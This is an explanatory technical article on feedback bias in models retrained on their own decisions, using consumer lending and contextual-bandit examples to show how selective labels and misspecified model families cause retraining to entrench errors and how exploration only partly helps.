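# Feedback bias in models retrained on their own decisions, and the limits of random exploration

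## How decisions select the data a model learns from

Feedback bias is error in a retrained model that arises because earlier decisions selected its training data. It can appear wherever an organisation acts on a model's predictions and then trains the next version on the results. Consumer lending is the usual example. A lender that makes three-month loans might use a model to predict whether each applicant would repay, based on the income, credit history and a few other facts stated in the application. The lender grants the loans that look profitable and refuses the rest. At the end of the quarter it knows which borrowers repaid but has learned nothing new about the people it refused. It then retrains the model on the quarter's loans and uses the new version for the next quarter's applications.

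Courts are in a similar position. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that a defendant who waits for trial in jail cannot fail to appear, so the court never observes whether that defendant would have appeared if released, which is what a risk score should predict.

### Terms and notation

Most of the vocabulary comes from work on contextual bandits, the branch of machine learning that deals with repeated choices where only the chosen option returns a result. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe the basic cycle of a decision system they built at Microsoft, in which a context arrives, the application picks an action, and a reward for that action comes back. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2020) is the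 source of the notation for models and truth. For the lender, the symbols mean the following.

- x is the context, everything the lender knows about a case before it decides (the application).
- a is the action, one of the decisions open to the lender (lend or refuse).
- r is the outcome of the action as a number, which bandit papers call the reward (the profit or loss on the loan).
- π(a|x) is the policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each context.
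- f(x,a) is the outcome model, which predicts the average outcome of action a in context x.
- f*(x,a) is the truth, the average outcome that action a really has in context x.

Suppose a loan earns the lender 100 if the borrower repays and costs it 600 if the borrower defaults. For an applicant with a predicted 90% chance of repaying, f(x, lend) is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30. Refusing earns 0, so lending looks better. At 80%, f(x, lend) is −40, so refusing looks better. The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest predicted value under the current outcome model, so here it lends to everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above six in seven, or about 86%.

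Logged data are the contexts, actions and outcomes recorded while a policy was in use. Agarwal and colleagues add the propensity to each record, which is the probability that the policy would take that action in that context. A greedy policy is deterministic, so every propensity in its log equals 1.

Under partial feedback, the log records the outcome of the action taken but not of the alternatives. A news site that shows a reader an article on politics learns whether the reader clicked on it, but learns nothing about the sports article it left out. By contrast, someone training an image classifier can use the true label to score any guess the classifier might have made. The lender faces an extreme form of partial feedback called selective labels, in which one of the decisions yields no outcome at all. The profit on a refused application is zero by definition, but the lender can't see whether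 the applicant would have repaid, so it can't check f(x, lend) for the people it turns away.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced this formulation to machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and D'Amour credits them with the term "selective labels" in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025). Their main example was bail. They wanted to compare an algorithm with judges, but outcomes were available only for defendants whom judges had released. Their method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Lenient judges release more defendants, so more outcomes are known among their cases, which can then be used to test a stricter rule.

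Several fields studied this problem before it had its current name. Medical statisticians have called it verification bias since Begg and Greenes wrote in 1983 about how estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when doctors send only some patients for the definitive test (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) traces related work in econometrics back to Heckman in 1979. Online learning theorists study a simplified version called apple tasting, a model from 2000 in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by predicting that it is and eating it (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, 2026).

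### Fit, decide, record, refit

Each quarter, the lender first fits the outcome model by choosing, from some family of functions, the f with the smallest total squared error, the sum of (f(x,a) − r)² over the logged cases. It then applies the greedy policy to new applications and records the outcomes of the loans it made. Finally, it refits the model, either on the latest quarter alone or on all the data so far. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) formalises this sequence with a score and a threshold. The lender sees every applicant's features but sees repayment only for applicants whose score reaches the threshold.

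Even the first model is trained on selected data, because the lender's early records depend on the decisions of an earlier rule or loan officer. If the model overrates a group of applicants, the lender approves them, they default, and the next model can learn from those defaults. But if the model underrates a group, the lender refuses them and never gets the repayment data that would show the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues state that without exploration, a system under partial feedback will reinforce its own biased decisions.

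Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce the bias. *SAYER* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested this at Microsoft's Azure cloud, where a policy decides how long to wait, from one to ten minutes, before rebooting an unresponsive machine. For two months Azure had always waited the full ten minutes, so its records showed what every shorter wait would have cost. The researchers reduced these complete records to the partial ones that a later, more optimised policy would have left, and used them to estimate the cost of a candidate policy. The estimate was off by 9%, and adding records did not shrink the error.

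Errors in recording can also distort the data. Agarwal and colleagues report that editors of the MSN news site sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the algorithm's choice, and that typical systems log only the override. Similarly, when a bank's branch managers overrule its model, the log may no longer show what the policy chose or with what probability. Delays in recording outcomes also cause distortion. On longer loans, early defaults are recorded well before full repayments, so a lender that retrains its model too soon will overestimate the default rate. To avoid this problem, the Microsoft system holds back all its records for the same fixed time.

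### Exploration and what it costs

The lender has to lend to some of the people it would otherwise refuse in order to learn about them. Exploration means taking actions other than the highest-rated one to learn their outcomes. The simplest scheme is ε-greedy, which picks an action uniformly at random in a share ε of cases and takes the highest-rated action in the rest. With K possible actions, the highest-rated action has probability 1 − ε + ε/K, and each of the others has probability ε/K. A lender with two actions and ε = 0.1 would grant one in twenty of the applications that its model rates as unprofitable. Every action then has some chance of entering the log in every context, though the highest-rated actions still make up most of it.

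Those loans cost money. Regret is the reward lost by comparison with the best available policy, and over T cases Krishnamurthy and colleagues write it as

R_T = Σₜ [ rₜ(π*(xₜ)) − rₜ(aₜ) ],

where rₜ(a) is the outcome that action a would have in case t and π* is the best policy. If the true average result of lending to some applicant is −40, an exploratory loan to that applicant adds 40 to expected regret. Refusing a good applicant adds regret as well, but this loss never shows up in the lender's accounts, which makes exploration look more expensive than it is. The choice of comparison also matters. Krishnamurthy and colleagues measure regret against the best policy of all, while other bandit papers measure it against the best policy in some fixed class. When the class is a poor match for the world, the second figure can be small while the lender is still losing a good deal.

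### Four problems that look alike

A lender whose model keeps misjudging applicants may be suffering from any of four problems, or several at once, and the remedies differ.

In the problem described so far, outcomes are missing because of the decision. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. He could check the new system's predictions against repayment data when it would have refused applicants the human loan officers had approved, but he had no such data for applicants the officers had refused and the system would have approved. Discussing a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, he shows that if an analyst compares such a system with a single set of officers and assumes nothing about the missing outcomes, the width of the resulting uncertainty is proportional to the share of applicants whom the officers refused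 but the system would have approved.

A model family can also be too simple to represent the truth. Suppose the chance of repayment climbs steeply with income up to some level and is flat above it, and the lender fits a straight line. The line will be wrong somewhere even if the lender grants every application and sees every outcome. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that its family of functions does not contain f*. The assumption that the family does contain f* is called realizability, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that many practical bandit algorithms depend on it.

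Decision-makers may act on information that the record lacks, which statisticians call unmeasured confounding. For example, a loan officer may refuse an applicant because of something noticed in a meeting that the form doesn't capture. Refused and accepted applicants with identical forms then differ in their real chances of repaying, and a model that fills in the missing outcomes from the accepted ones will be too optimistic about the refused. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, examined personal loan applications at a large Australian bank and found that different assumptions about this hidden information led to sizeable differences in which applicants a model would label high-risk. A computed policy that uses only x prevents the officer's hidden information from affecting decisions, but applicants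 still choose whether to accept the terms they get, for reasons the record may lack. Even if the record held all the relevant information, refused applicants' outcomes would still be missing, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the standard corrections for selected samples often fail under selective labels even in that case.

Finally, decisions can change how people behave. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) defines performativity as the causal influence that predictions have on their own target. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. In this case the model changes the population itself. Under selective labels alone, the model's predictions don't affect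 who applies or how likely they are to repay, only which applicants' outcomes the lender sees.

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops into five types, according to the part of the system that a decision changes. Lending can contain all five types.

| Loop | What the decision changes | In lending |
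|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
| Individual | A person's real circumstances | A loan alters the borrower's actual ability to repay |
| Feature | The recorded facts about a person | Repaying raises the borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it |
| ML model | The data for training and testing | Only granted loans enter the training set |
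| Outcome | The result itself | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

Only the "ML model" loop produces feedback bias. The other four change the applicants, their records or their results, so they are closer to performative effects. Loops are not always harmful. In Pagan and colleagues' simulation of a recommender system, a feature loop gradually removed an initial error that understated one group's interests, whereas a sampling loop shrank one group from 504 of 1,000 users to 89.

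From here on, we assume both that some outcomes are missing and that the model family is too simple to contain the truth. Each problem is milder alone. If the family contains the truth and the granted loans vary enough to identify it, missing outcomes make the lender's estimates less precise but not systematically wrong. If the family is too simple but every outcome is observed, refitting keeps producing roughly the same approximation. When both problems are present, the approximation depends on which loans the previous model approved. Lécuyer and colleagues warn that retraining a misspecified model on partial feedback from its predecessor perpetuates the predecessor's biases.

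Valdrighi and colleagues give an example in which nobody reacts to the model and every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants belong to one type, and the rest belong to another. The model has a single adjustable number, which can be zero or positive. Raising it increases the score of the rarer type and lowers the score of the common type by the same amount, so no value can represent that everyone repays. If the lender had outcomes for all applicants, the best fit would be zero, which treats the two types alike. But a lender that starts from any positive value lends only to the rarer type, sees all those loans repaid, and raises the number to the highest value allowed at the next refit. It then continues to refuse the common type, even though all of them would repay.

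## How the earlier policy shapes a misspecified model

The previous model's influence on the next one follows from the arithmetic of least squares. Suppose a lender has a long log from a policy π. Applications came from a fixed population, and each outcome r equalled f*(x,a) plus noise that averages zero. For any candidate model f, the error on one record is

f(x,a) − r = [f(x,a) − f*(x,a)] + [f*(x,a) − r].

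Squaring the right-hand side gives three terms. The square of the second bracket is pure noise, the same for every candidate. The product of the two brackets averages zero, because f* is the average of r. Only the square of the first bracket separates one candidate from another, so with enough records least squares picks the f that minimises

L_π(f) = E_x [ Σ_a π(a|x) (f(x,a) − f*(x,a))² ],

where E_x is the average over contexts. The policy enters as a weight. If it granted loans to some group 5% of the time, a mistake about loans to that group counts for a twentieth of what it would count if the lender had granted them all.

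If the model family contains f*, these weights don't change the best fit, which is f* whichever policy produced the log. Setting f = f* makes every squared term zero, and under coverage every weight is positive, so any model that differs from f* over some range of contexts does worse. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) similarly states that reweighting the data may be unnecessary for finding the best predictor when the model is correctly specified.

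If the family does not contain f*, no candidate brings L_π to zero. Least squares then trades larger errors where the weights are small for smaller errors where they are large. In the earlier example, a straight line is fitted to repayment chances that rise with income and then level off. If the log contains mostly low-income borrowers, the line is steep and overestimates the repayment chances of high-income borrowers, while a log of mostly high-income borrowers gives a nearly flat line that overestimates those of low-income borrowers. Each line is the correct least-squares fit to its own log. Ten times as many loans under the same policy would bring the estimate closer to that policy's best line, but not to the other policy's.

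Statisticians know this dependence well. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) shows that when data are spread along the same curve in two different ways, the best-fitting lines differ in both slope and intercept. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a model as misspecified if the quantity it estimates depends on where the observations fall.

### Two actions and a straight line

Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, use an example small enough to work by hand. The context x is a single number, uniform between 0 and 1. Action 1 pays 1 on average when x is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below. Action 2 pays 0.5 on average whatever x is. The analyst fits a separate straight line for each action. (Subtracting 0.5 from every payoff turns this into a lending problem, in which action 2 is refusal and action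 1 is a loan that gains 0.5 on good applicants and loses 0.5 on bad ones.)

First let the policy choose between the two actions by a fair coin, so that the log records action 1 evenly over all contexts. The best line for action 1 then follows from the usual regression formulas:

- The mean of x is 1/2, and so is the mean payoff.
- The mean of x times the payoff is the integral of x from 0.5 to 1, which is 3/8.
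- The covariance is 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8, and the variance of x is 1/12.
- The slope is (1/8) ÷ (1/12) = 1.5, and the intercept is 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.5 = −0.25.

So f(x,1) = −0.25 + 1.5x. This line describes the payoff poorly. It predicts −0.25 at the left end, where the true payoff is 0, and 1.25 at the right end, where the true payoff is 1, and it misses by about 0.5 on either side of the jump. Its mean squared error is 1/16. But it crosses 0.5, the value of action 2, at exactly x = 0.5, so the greedy policy takes action 2 below that point and action 1 above it. This policy earns 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 per case, which is the most any policy can earn.

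Now the analyst refits on the log of that greedy policy. Action 1 appears in it only for x above 0.5, where it pays 1. The line f(x,1) = 1 fits those payoffs without error, and no other line does. Action 2 appears only below 0.5, and its line stays at 0.5. Since 1 is more than 0.5, the new greedy policy takes action 1 in every context and earns 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Flipping a coin earns the same. The best possible policy has left a log from which least squares recovers a policy no better than chance. (The failures of action 1 then enter the log and move the line again.)

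The analyst's usual checks would miss this. Between the two fits, the mean squared error for action 1, excluding noise, fell from 1/16 to zero on the log but rose from 1/16 to 1/2 over all contexts. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) explains that a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range, because approximations work better there. A lender that validates each new model on the loans it granted could easily mistake the second fit for an improvement.

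Part of the problem is lack of coverage, since the greedy policy never tries action 1 below 0.5. Misspecification makes it worse. If the analyst had used a correct family, with one payoff level for each half of the range, the log would leave the lower level undetermined, and a careful analyst would notice that. The log does determine the straight line, which extends the value 1 from the upper half into the lower half, with a standard error that shrinks with every new record. Occasional random trials of action 1 below 0.5 would only partly correct the line.

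### How little misspecification it takes

A straight line fits a step poorly, so the example may look contrived. The 2020 paper by Krishnamurthy and colleagues that introduced it addresses this concern with a family of cases. Action 1 gives a reward of 0.1 for almost all contexts and 1 in a thin strip of width θ at the top of the range. Action 2's reward falls linearly from 1, so a linear model represents it exactly. Under uniform logging, the best linear model's mean squared error is at most θ/2, so narrowing the strip can make the error as small as desired.

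The best linear model again leads to the best policy, which uses action 1 only in the strip. In that policy's log, action 1 again has a reward of 1 every time, so the refitted model predicts 1 everywhere and chooses action 1 for everybody. However thin the strip, the regret is at least 0.4275 per case, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. The result also weakens a common safeguard, LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that favours actions whose estimates are still uncertain. LinUCB computes this uncertainty by assuming that the linear model is true, so given enough data from the best policy, its confidence intervals narrow around the refitted model's wrong predictions.

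In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) study how large the damage can get in general. They assume that some model in the family is within ε∞ of the truth everywhere, and that no input is more than C times as common in the new cases as in the training data. For logged decisions, an input is a context and an action, so if the population stays the same, C is the largest ratio of the new policy's probability of an action to the old policy's. They prove that even with unlimited data, least squares can have a squared error of almost C × ε∞² on the new cases, although some model in the family has a squared error of at most ε∞².

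Their construction needs only two candidate models. Suppose the first is off by 0.1 everywhere, and the second is exactly right on 95% of the log and off by just under 0.447 on the other 5%. The first has a mean squared error of 0.01, and the second has just under 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so least squares selects the second. If the new policy takes only the actions that made up that 5%, C is 20, and the second model's squared error on the new policy's cases is almost 0.2, compared with 0.01 for the first.

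The same authors propose a remedy, disagreement-based regression, which compares two candidates only on records where their predictions differ by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the comparison would exclude the 95% of the log where the two candidates' predictions are within 0.1 of each other, and the first candidate would win on the rest. The method's guarantee assumes that the average outcome for a given input is the same in the log and in the new cases.

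### Average misspecification

These examples make it awkward to say how misspecified a family is. The error of the best fit depends on the log, and in the two-action example the greedy log gives an error of zero. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' 2021 paper therefore takes the worst case over policies. Krishnamurthy and colleagues define

B = max_π min_f E_x [ Σ_a π(a|x) (f(x,a) − f*(x,a))² ],

and call √B the average misspecification error. For each policy, one finds the model in the family with the smallest squared error under that policy. B is the largest of these smallest errors. The maximum runs over policies that depend on the context only through some model in the family, which includes greedy and ε-greedy policies.

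In the two-action example, the family represents action 2 exactly, so all the error comes from action 1. The smallest achievable squared error is zero under the greedy log, 1/32 under the coin-flip log (where half the records are of action 1) and 1/16 under a policy that always takes action 1. This error never falls as action 1's share of the records grows, so its maximum is 1/16 and √B is 0.25.

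*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) describes an older, uniform measure, which is the largest gap between the truth and the best model at any context and action. In the same case this measure is 0.5, because a line has only one value at the jump and must miss either 0 or 1 by at least 0.5. It hardly changes in the thin-strip cases, however narrow the strip, so it can make a family look much worse than it is for most applicants. Foster and colleagues instead take the squared gap for the worst action in each context and average it over the contexts that arrive. For the two-action example, this again gives 0.25.

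B limits what any bandit algorithm of this type can achieve. With K actions, Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct cases in which every policy based on models in the family loses an amount of order √(KB) per case, and this loss doesn't shrink as cases accumulate. They also give an algorithm that keeps the loss from misspecification to that order by returning to an earlier policy when rewards fall unexpectedly. But B only measures how well the family can fit a log on the mix of contexts and actions in that log. The second fit in the two-action example is perfect by that measure, and the harm came from using it on contexts where the log had no records of action 1.

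### Do flexible models escape?

This problem may be limited to an older generation of models, such as linear ones. A large neural network can represent almost any pattern, and if the model family contains f*, the best fit does not depend on the policy's weights.

The best case for this view comes from Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*. They studied overparameterised outcome models, which have enough capacity to match every training record exactly. Such a model has no need to trade an error in one place against an error in another. Whichever action the policy happened to record in a given case, the same set of predictions would have been optimal. If τ is the lowest propensity of any action in any context, they prove that the regret of the greedy policy is at most

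(2/√τ) × the root mean squared error of the model under the logging policy.

So whatever makes large networks accurate predictors in ordinary supervised learning also makes them good at choosing actions.

The bound requires τ to be above zero, and a greedy log fails that condition. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the second fit in the two-action example, which has zero error under its log and a regret of 0.25. A large network trained on the same log would have the same problem. The log shows action 1 earning a reward of 1 above x = 0.5 and has no records below. The network could represent the true step, but the log gives no evidence for it over a constant 1, because both fit the records perfectly. Even with coverage, the bound can be loose. Under ε-greedy with two actions and ε = 0.1, τ is 0.05 and the multiplier is about 9, so a root mean squared error of 0.05 is compatible with a regret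 of up to 0.45.

Missing features are harder to deal with because a more flexible model doesn't help. A feature missing from the record does no harm if no earlier decision depended on it, because the model then learns the average over people who differ in that feature. If the earlier policy did use it, the result is the unmeasured confounding described earlier. Suppose that among applicants with identical forms, half have stable jobs and repay 95% of the time, the other half repay 75% of the time, and loan officers lend only to the first half. Any model trained on their log, however large, will predict 95% for that form and, at the earlier prices (a gain of 100 on repayment, a loss of 600 on default), an expected profit of 65. A lender that then grants every application with that form gets 85% repayment and loses 5 per loan. The same thing happens without loan officers if the lender's old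 model used a feature that the new one leaves out. In the derivation above, the product of the two brackets no longer averages zero, and the assumption that Amortila and colleagues rely on fails.

More flexible models also need more data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a richer family has a smaller B but a larger estimation error, and their algorithm has to explore more when the family is richer. Data are scarcest in the parts of the log that the earlier policy avoided. A lender with thirty loans to some group can't let a large network follow all thirty outcomes, so it adds regularisation, a penalty on complicated fits, or stops training early. The network then pools that group with better-recorded ones, and its fit again depends on how the earlier policy weighted the data.

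The same distinction applies to kernel ridge regression, a flexible method with an explicit penalty. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) summarises results showing that the ordinary unweighted method has the best worst-case error rate any method can reach, provided the truth lies in the model family, the penalty is well chosen and the ratios between new and old data aren't too extreme. If the truth lies outside the family, the unweighted fit fails to converge to the best approximation for the new cases. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) adds that weighting can bring the fit closer to the truth in that case.

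Experiments on weighting provide an indirect test for neural networks, because multiplying a record's loss by a weight changes L_π just as a change in the policy's probability would. If a network ends up with the same fit under any weights, the proportions in the log shouldn't affect its fit much either. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, with weights that ranged from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but it was gone after 1,000 passes through the data. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

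They argue that when a network can separate the classes perfectly, the positions of the training examples determine its boundary, and weighting the examples doesn't move them. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weighting's effect. So did batch normalisation, a rescaling step between layers, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

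Later work has narrowed this finding. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the loss function rather than the size of the network. Weights still matter in overparameterised models if the loss falls off more slowly than the standard cross-entropy loss. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study the common shortcut of keeping a large trained network fixed and refitting only its last layer. The number of parameters is then often comparable to the number of records, and weights still work, but they have to be larger than the class sizes suggest. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data and there are five records per parameter, the weight that equalises the error rates is 7, whereas the ratio of class sizes is 4. With fewer than two and a half records per parameter, no weight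 equalises them. The best weight also grew as records became scarcer in tests on photographs from two standard collections.

The effect of weighting also depends on how long the model trains. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare ones apart only at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both versions reach the same final fit, which matches each outcome exactly. A lender could not safely use that fit. It needs to know whether a borrower's chance of repaying is above or below 86%, and estimating that chance means averaging over similar borrowers who repaid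 and who didn't.

The evidence is mixed. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication of Byrd and Lipton, found the same early effect of class weights, but weighting made hardly any difference when the inputs themselves shifted, possibly because the test data were unsuitable. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods which re-estimate the weights during training perform strongly on large modern datasets, which would be surprising if the mix of training data had no effect on deep networks. Most of these experiments weight classes of images rather than actions, so they apply to lending only by analogy.

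Another result from Byrd and Lipton weakens the case for flexible models even where weights have no effect. When they deleted some examples of one class instead of reducing their weight, the trained network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the remaining examples did not undo the shift. A lending policy also leaves examples out of its log, because refused loans produce no repayment records to reweight.

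## What repeated retraining leads to

The examples so far stop after one or two refits, but a lender that retrains every quarter repeats the same steps for years. To study the long run, we can treat retraining as a map T from one policy to the next. For any policy π, T(π) is the greedy policy of the outcome model fitted to a long log collected under π. With enough data, random variation in the log barely affects the fitted model, so each policy has one definite successor.

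If retraining returns the same policy, so that T(π) = π, the policy's errors persist through every refit. Otherwise, each refit may produce a worse policy, or the refits may cycle among a few policies. The result depends on the model family, what the lender records, and whether it refits on only the latest batch or on all past data.

### The two-action example on the latest batch

In the two-action example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 when x is below it, and action 2 always gives a reward of 0.5. The second fit, f(x,1) = 1, led the policy to choose action 1 in every context.

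In the next round, action 2 has no new records, so suppose the analyst keeps the old estimate of 0.5. Action 1's records now cover the whole range evenly, as they did under the coin flip, so least squares returns −0.25 + 1.5x and the analyst uses the best policy again. Fitting the model to that policy's log again gives f(x,1) = 1. The two fits alternate forever, and the average reward switches between 0.75 and 0.5.

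One policy between these two does reproduce itself. Suppose the analyst takes action 1 above some threshold s, with s below 0.5, and let L = 1 − s be the width of the range that action 1's records cover. The line for those records follows from the same regression formulas as before:

- Half a unit of the range pays 1, so the mean payoff is 1/(2L).
- The covariance of x and the payoff is (2L − 1)/(8L), and the variance of x is L²/12.
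- The slope is therefore 3(2L − 1)/(2L³).
- At the left end of the records, where x = s, the line has the value 1/(2L) − 3(2L − 1)/(4L²).

The greedy policy switches to action 1 where this line crosses 0.5, so the threshold stays where it is only if the line equals 0.5 at the left end. Multiplying that condition through by 4L² gives 2L² + 4L − 3 = 0, so L = (√10 − 2)/2 ≈ 0.581 and s ≈ 0.419.

This policy earns about 0.709 per case, close to the best possible 0.75. It falls short because it takes action 1 on contexts between 0.419 and 0.5 and earns nothing there. The analyst sees all of these failures, which make up 14% of action 1's records. But the line still predicts between 0.5 and 0.6 for these contexts, because lowering it there would worsen the fit elsewhere.

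An analyst who refits on the latest batch alone will not stay at this policy. For a threshold s below 0.5, the next threshold is

T(s) = (1 + s)/2 − s(1 − s)² / (3(1 − 2s)),

where a result of zero or less means action 1 everywhere. At s = 0.419 the slope of T is about −2.8, so each refit multiplies a small deviation by 2.8 and reverses its direction. Starting from 0.42, the thresholds are 0.416, 0.427, 0.392 and 0.472. The refit after that takes action 1 everywhere, and the alternation begins.

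### Pooling all past batches

Pooling the batches changes the result. Suppose the log starts with one coin-flip batch, every later batch is the same size, and the analyst refits on all of them together. The calculation keeps running totals of the quantities the regression needs and adds each new policy's records to them.

| Refit | Threshold, latest batch only | Reward per case | Threshold, all batches | Reward per case |
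|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | action 1 everywhere | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.722 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.430 | 0.715 |
| 4 | action 1 everywhere | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.712 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.422 | 0.711 |

When the model is retrained on the pooled records from all rounds, its threshold approaches 0.419. This is the only value it could settle at, because records from a settled policy would eventually make up nearly all of the pool, and 0.419 is the only threshold that stays the same when the model is retrained on the records it produces. The first batch of records has little effect on this. If that batch comes from the best policy instead of coin flips, the first retrained policy takes action 1 everywhere, and the next three thresholds are 0.469, 0.453 and 0.443.

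Pooling the batches is clearly better than using only the latest one, which earns 0.625 on average. But even with pooling, the first refit produces the best policy, and each later refit is slightly worse despite using more data.

Pooling stops the alternation because each new batch is a smaller part of the log than the one before. From a threshold of 0.43, a full step of T lands at 0.38, which is further from 0.419, but a tenth of that step would reach 0.425, which is closer. Economists have studied such gradual learning. Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, consider people who forecast by least squares while their forecasts influence what they are forecasting. Whether beliefs and reality converge can depend on the behaviour of a differential equation that describes many small updates. Esponda, Pouzo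 and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, obtain a similar result for a learner whose model is wrong. They find that the key to predicting the learner's behaviour is how often it has taken each action.

### Regret that falls and then rises

Real logs are noisy, and practical algorithms explore. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the two-action example 50 times with FALCON+, a bandit algorithm that assumes the model family contains the truth. FALCON+ works in epochs, each twice as long as the last, and fits its model only to the previous epoch's data. It takes each lower-rated action with probability

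1 / (K + γ × gap),

where K is the number of actions and the gap is the difference between the highest predicted reward and that action's predicted reward. The number γ grows from epoch to epoch as the algorithm becomes more confident in its estimates. With two actions and a gap of 0.6, the lower-rated action has a probability of 12.5% at γ = 10 but only about 0.17% at γ = 1,000.

For about the first seven epochs, the algorithm chose almost at random, and its fitted lines stayed close to the coin-flip fit. By the eighth epoch, γ was large enough that the algorithm followed the best policy closely. This skewed the data, so the ninth epoch's model was very different. Mistakes in the ninth epoch produced the missing records of action 1, so the tenth epoch's model was good again. Individual runs kept swinging between low and high regret in this way, while regret averaged over the runs fell at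 first and later rose.

The later rise in regret matters more in practice than the swings. A team that tested the algorithm only briefly would see regret falling and conclude that it worked. Exploration protects the early epochs, but the algorithm reduces it on the assumption that its model is right.

In their earlier paper, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the same example with LinUCB, the algorithm that favours uncertain actions, and updated the model after every 100 observations. After a few hundred observations, the fitted lines were close to the coin-flip fit and regret was small. Regret then rose as the algorithm gathered more data under its own nearly optimal policy. This is probably because LinUCB fits its model to all past data, so the threshold drifts away from 0.5 as greedy records accumulate, as in the pooled calculation above.

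Smaller errors in the model family can be harmless. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) compares ζ, the largest error of the best linear model, with Δ, the smallest difference in reward between the best action and any other. If ζ is below roughly Δ/√d, where d is the number of features, the paper's algorithm has the same regret bound as it would with a correct model, up to logarithmic factors. It does this by fitting only to contexts where its estimates are still uncertain. If ζ is above roughly that level, efficient learning is impossible in general.

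The two-action example is outside the safe range because ζ and Δ are both 0.5 and the two lines have four coefficients in total. Lending would usually be outside it too, because some applicants are close to break-even. This makes Δ close to zero, so the condition would require an almost perfect model.

### Refusals that confirm themselves

At the threshold of 0.419, the analyst sees the failures but the line can't fit them. A lender that wrongly refuses people, by contrast, never sees the repayments that would prove it wrong. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) analyses this case. In its setting, a loan earns 1 − c if the borrower repays and loses c otherwise, so the lender breaks even when the chance of repayment equals c.

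Their Proposition 1 concerns a single refit. Suppose the first policy is a fixed cut-off that refuses some group of applicants who would repay often enough to be profitable. Then at least one of the policies that look best on the first policy's data is worse than the truly best policy. The proof uses the fact that the lender has outcomes only for people it accepted, so any two policies that agree on those people look equally good, whatever they do with the rest. A policy that keeps refusing the profitable group is therefore among those that look best. The lender need not choose that policy, and a model that extrapolates in the right way could correctly favour a better one.

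Proposition 2 extends the argument to many refits. It calls an update non-exploring if nobody whom the old policy refused would get a loan under the new one. Suppose the first policy refuses everyone the best policy would refuse and some others as well, and suppose each update t is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δₜ. Then

Pr(π_T ≠ π*) > 1 − Σₜ δₜ,

where the sum runs from t = 0 to T. If each of twenty terms in the sum is 0.001, the lender has less than a 2% chance of having reached the best policy. Kilbertus and colleagues give gradient-boosted trees as an example of a method that can behave this way, because it changes its decisions only in response to errors on the training data. If every granted loan is repaid, there are no errors to respond to.

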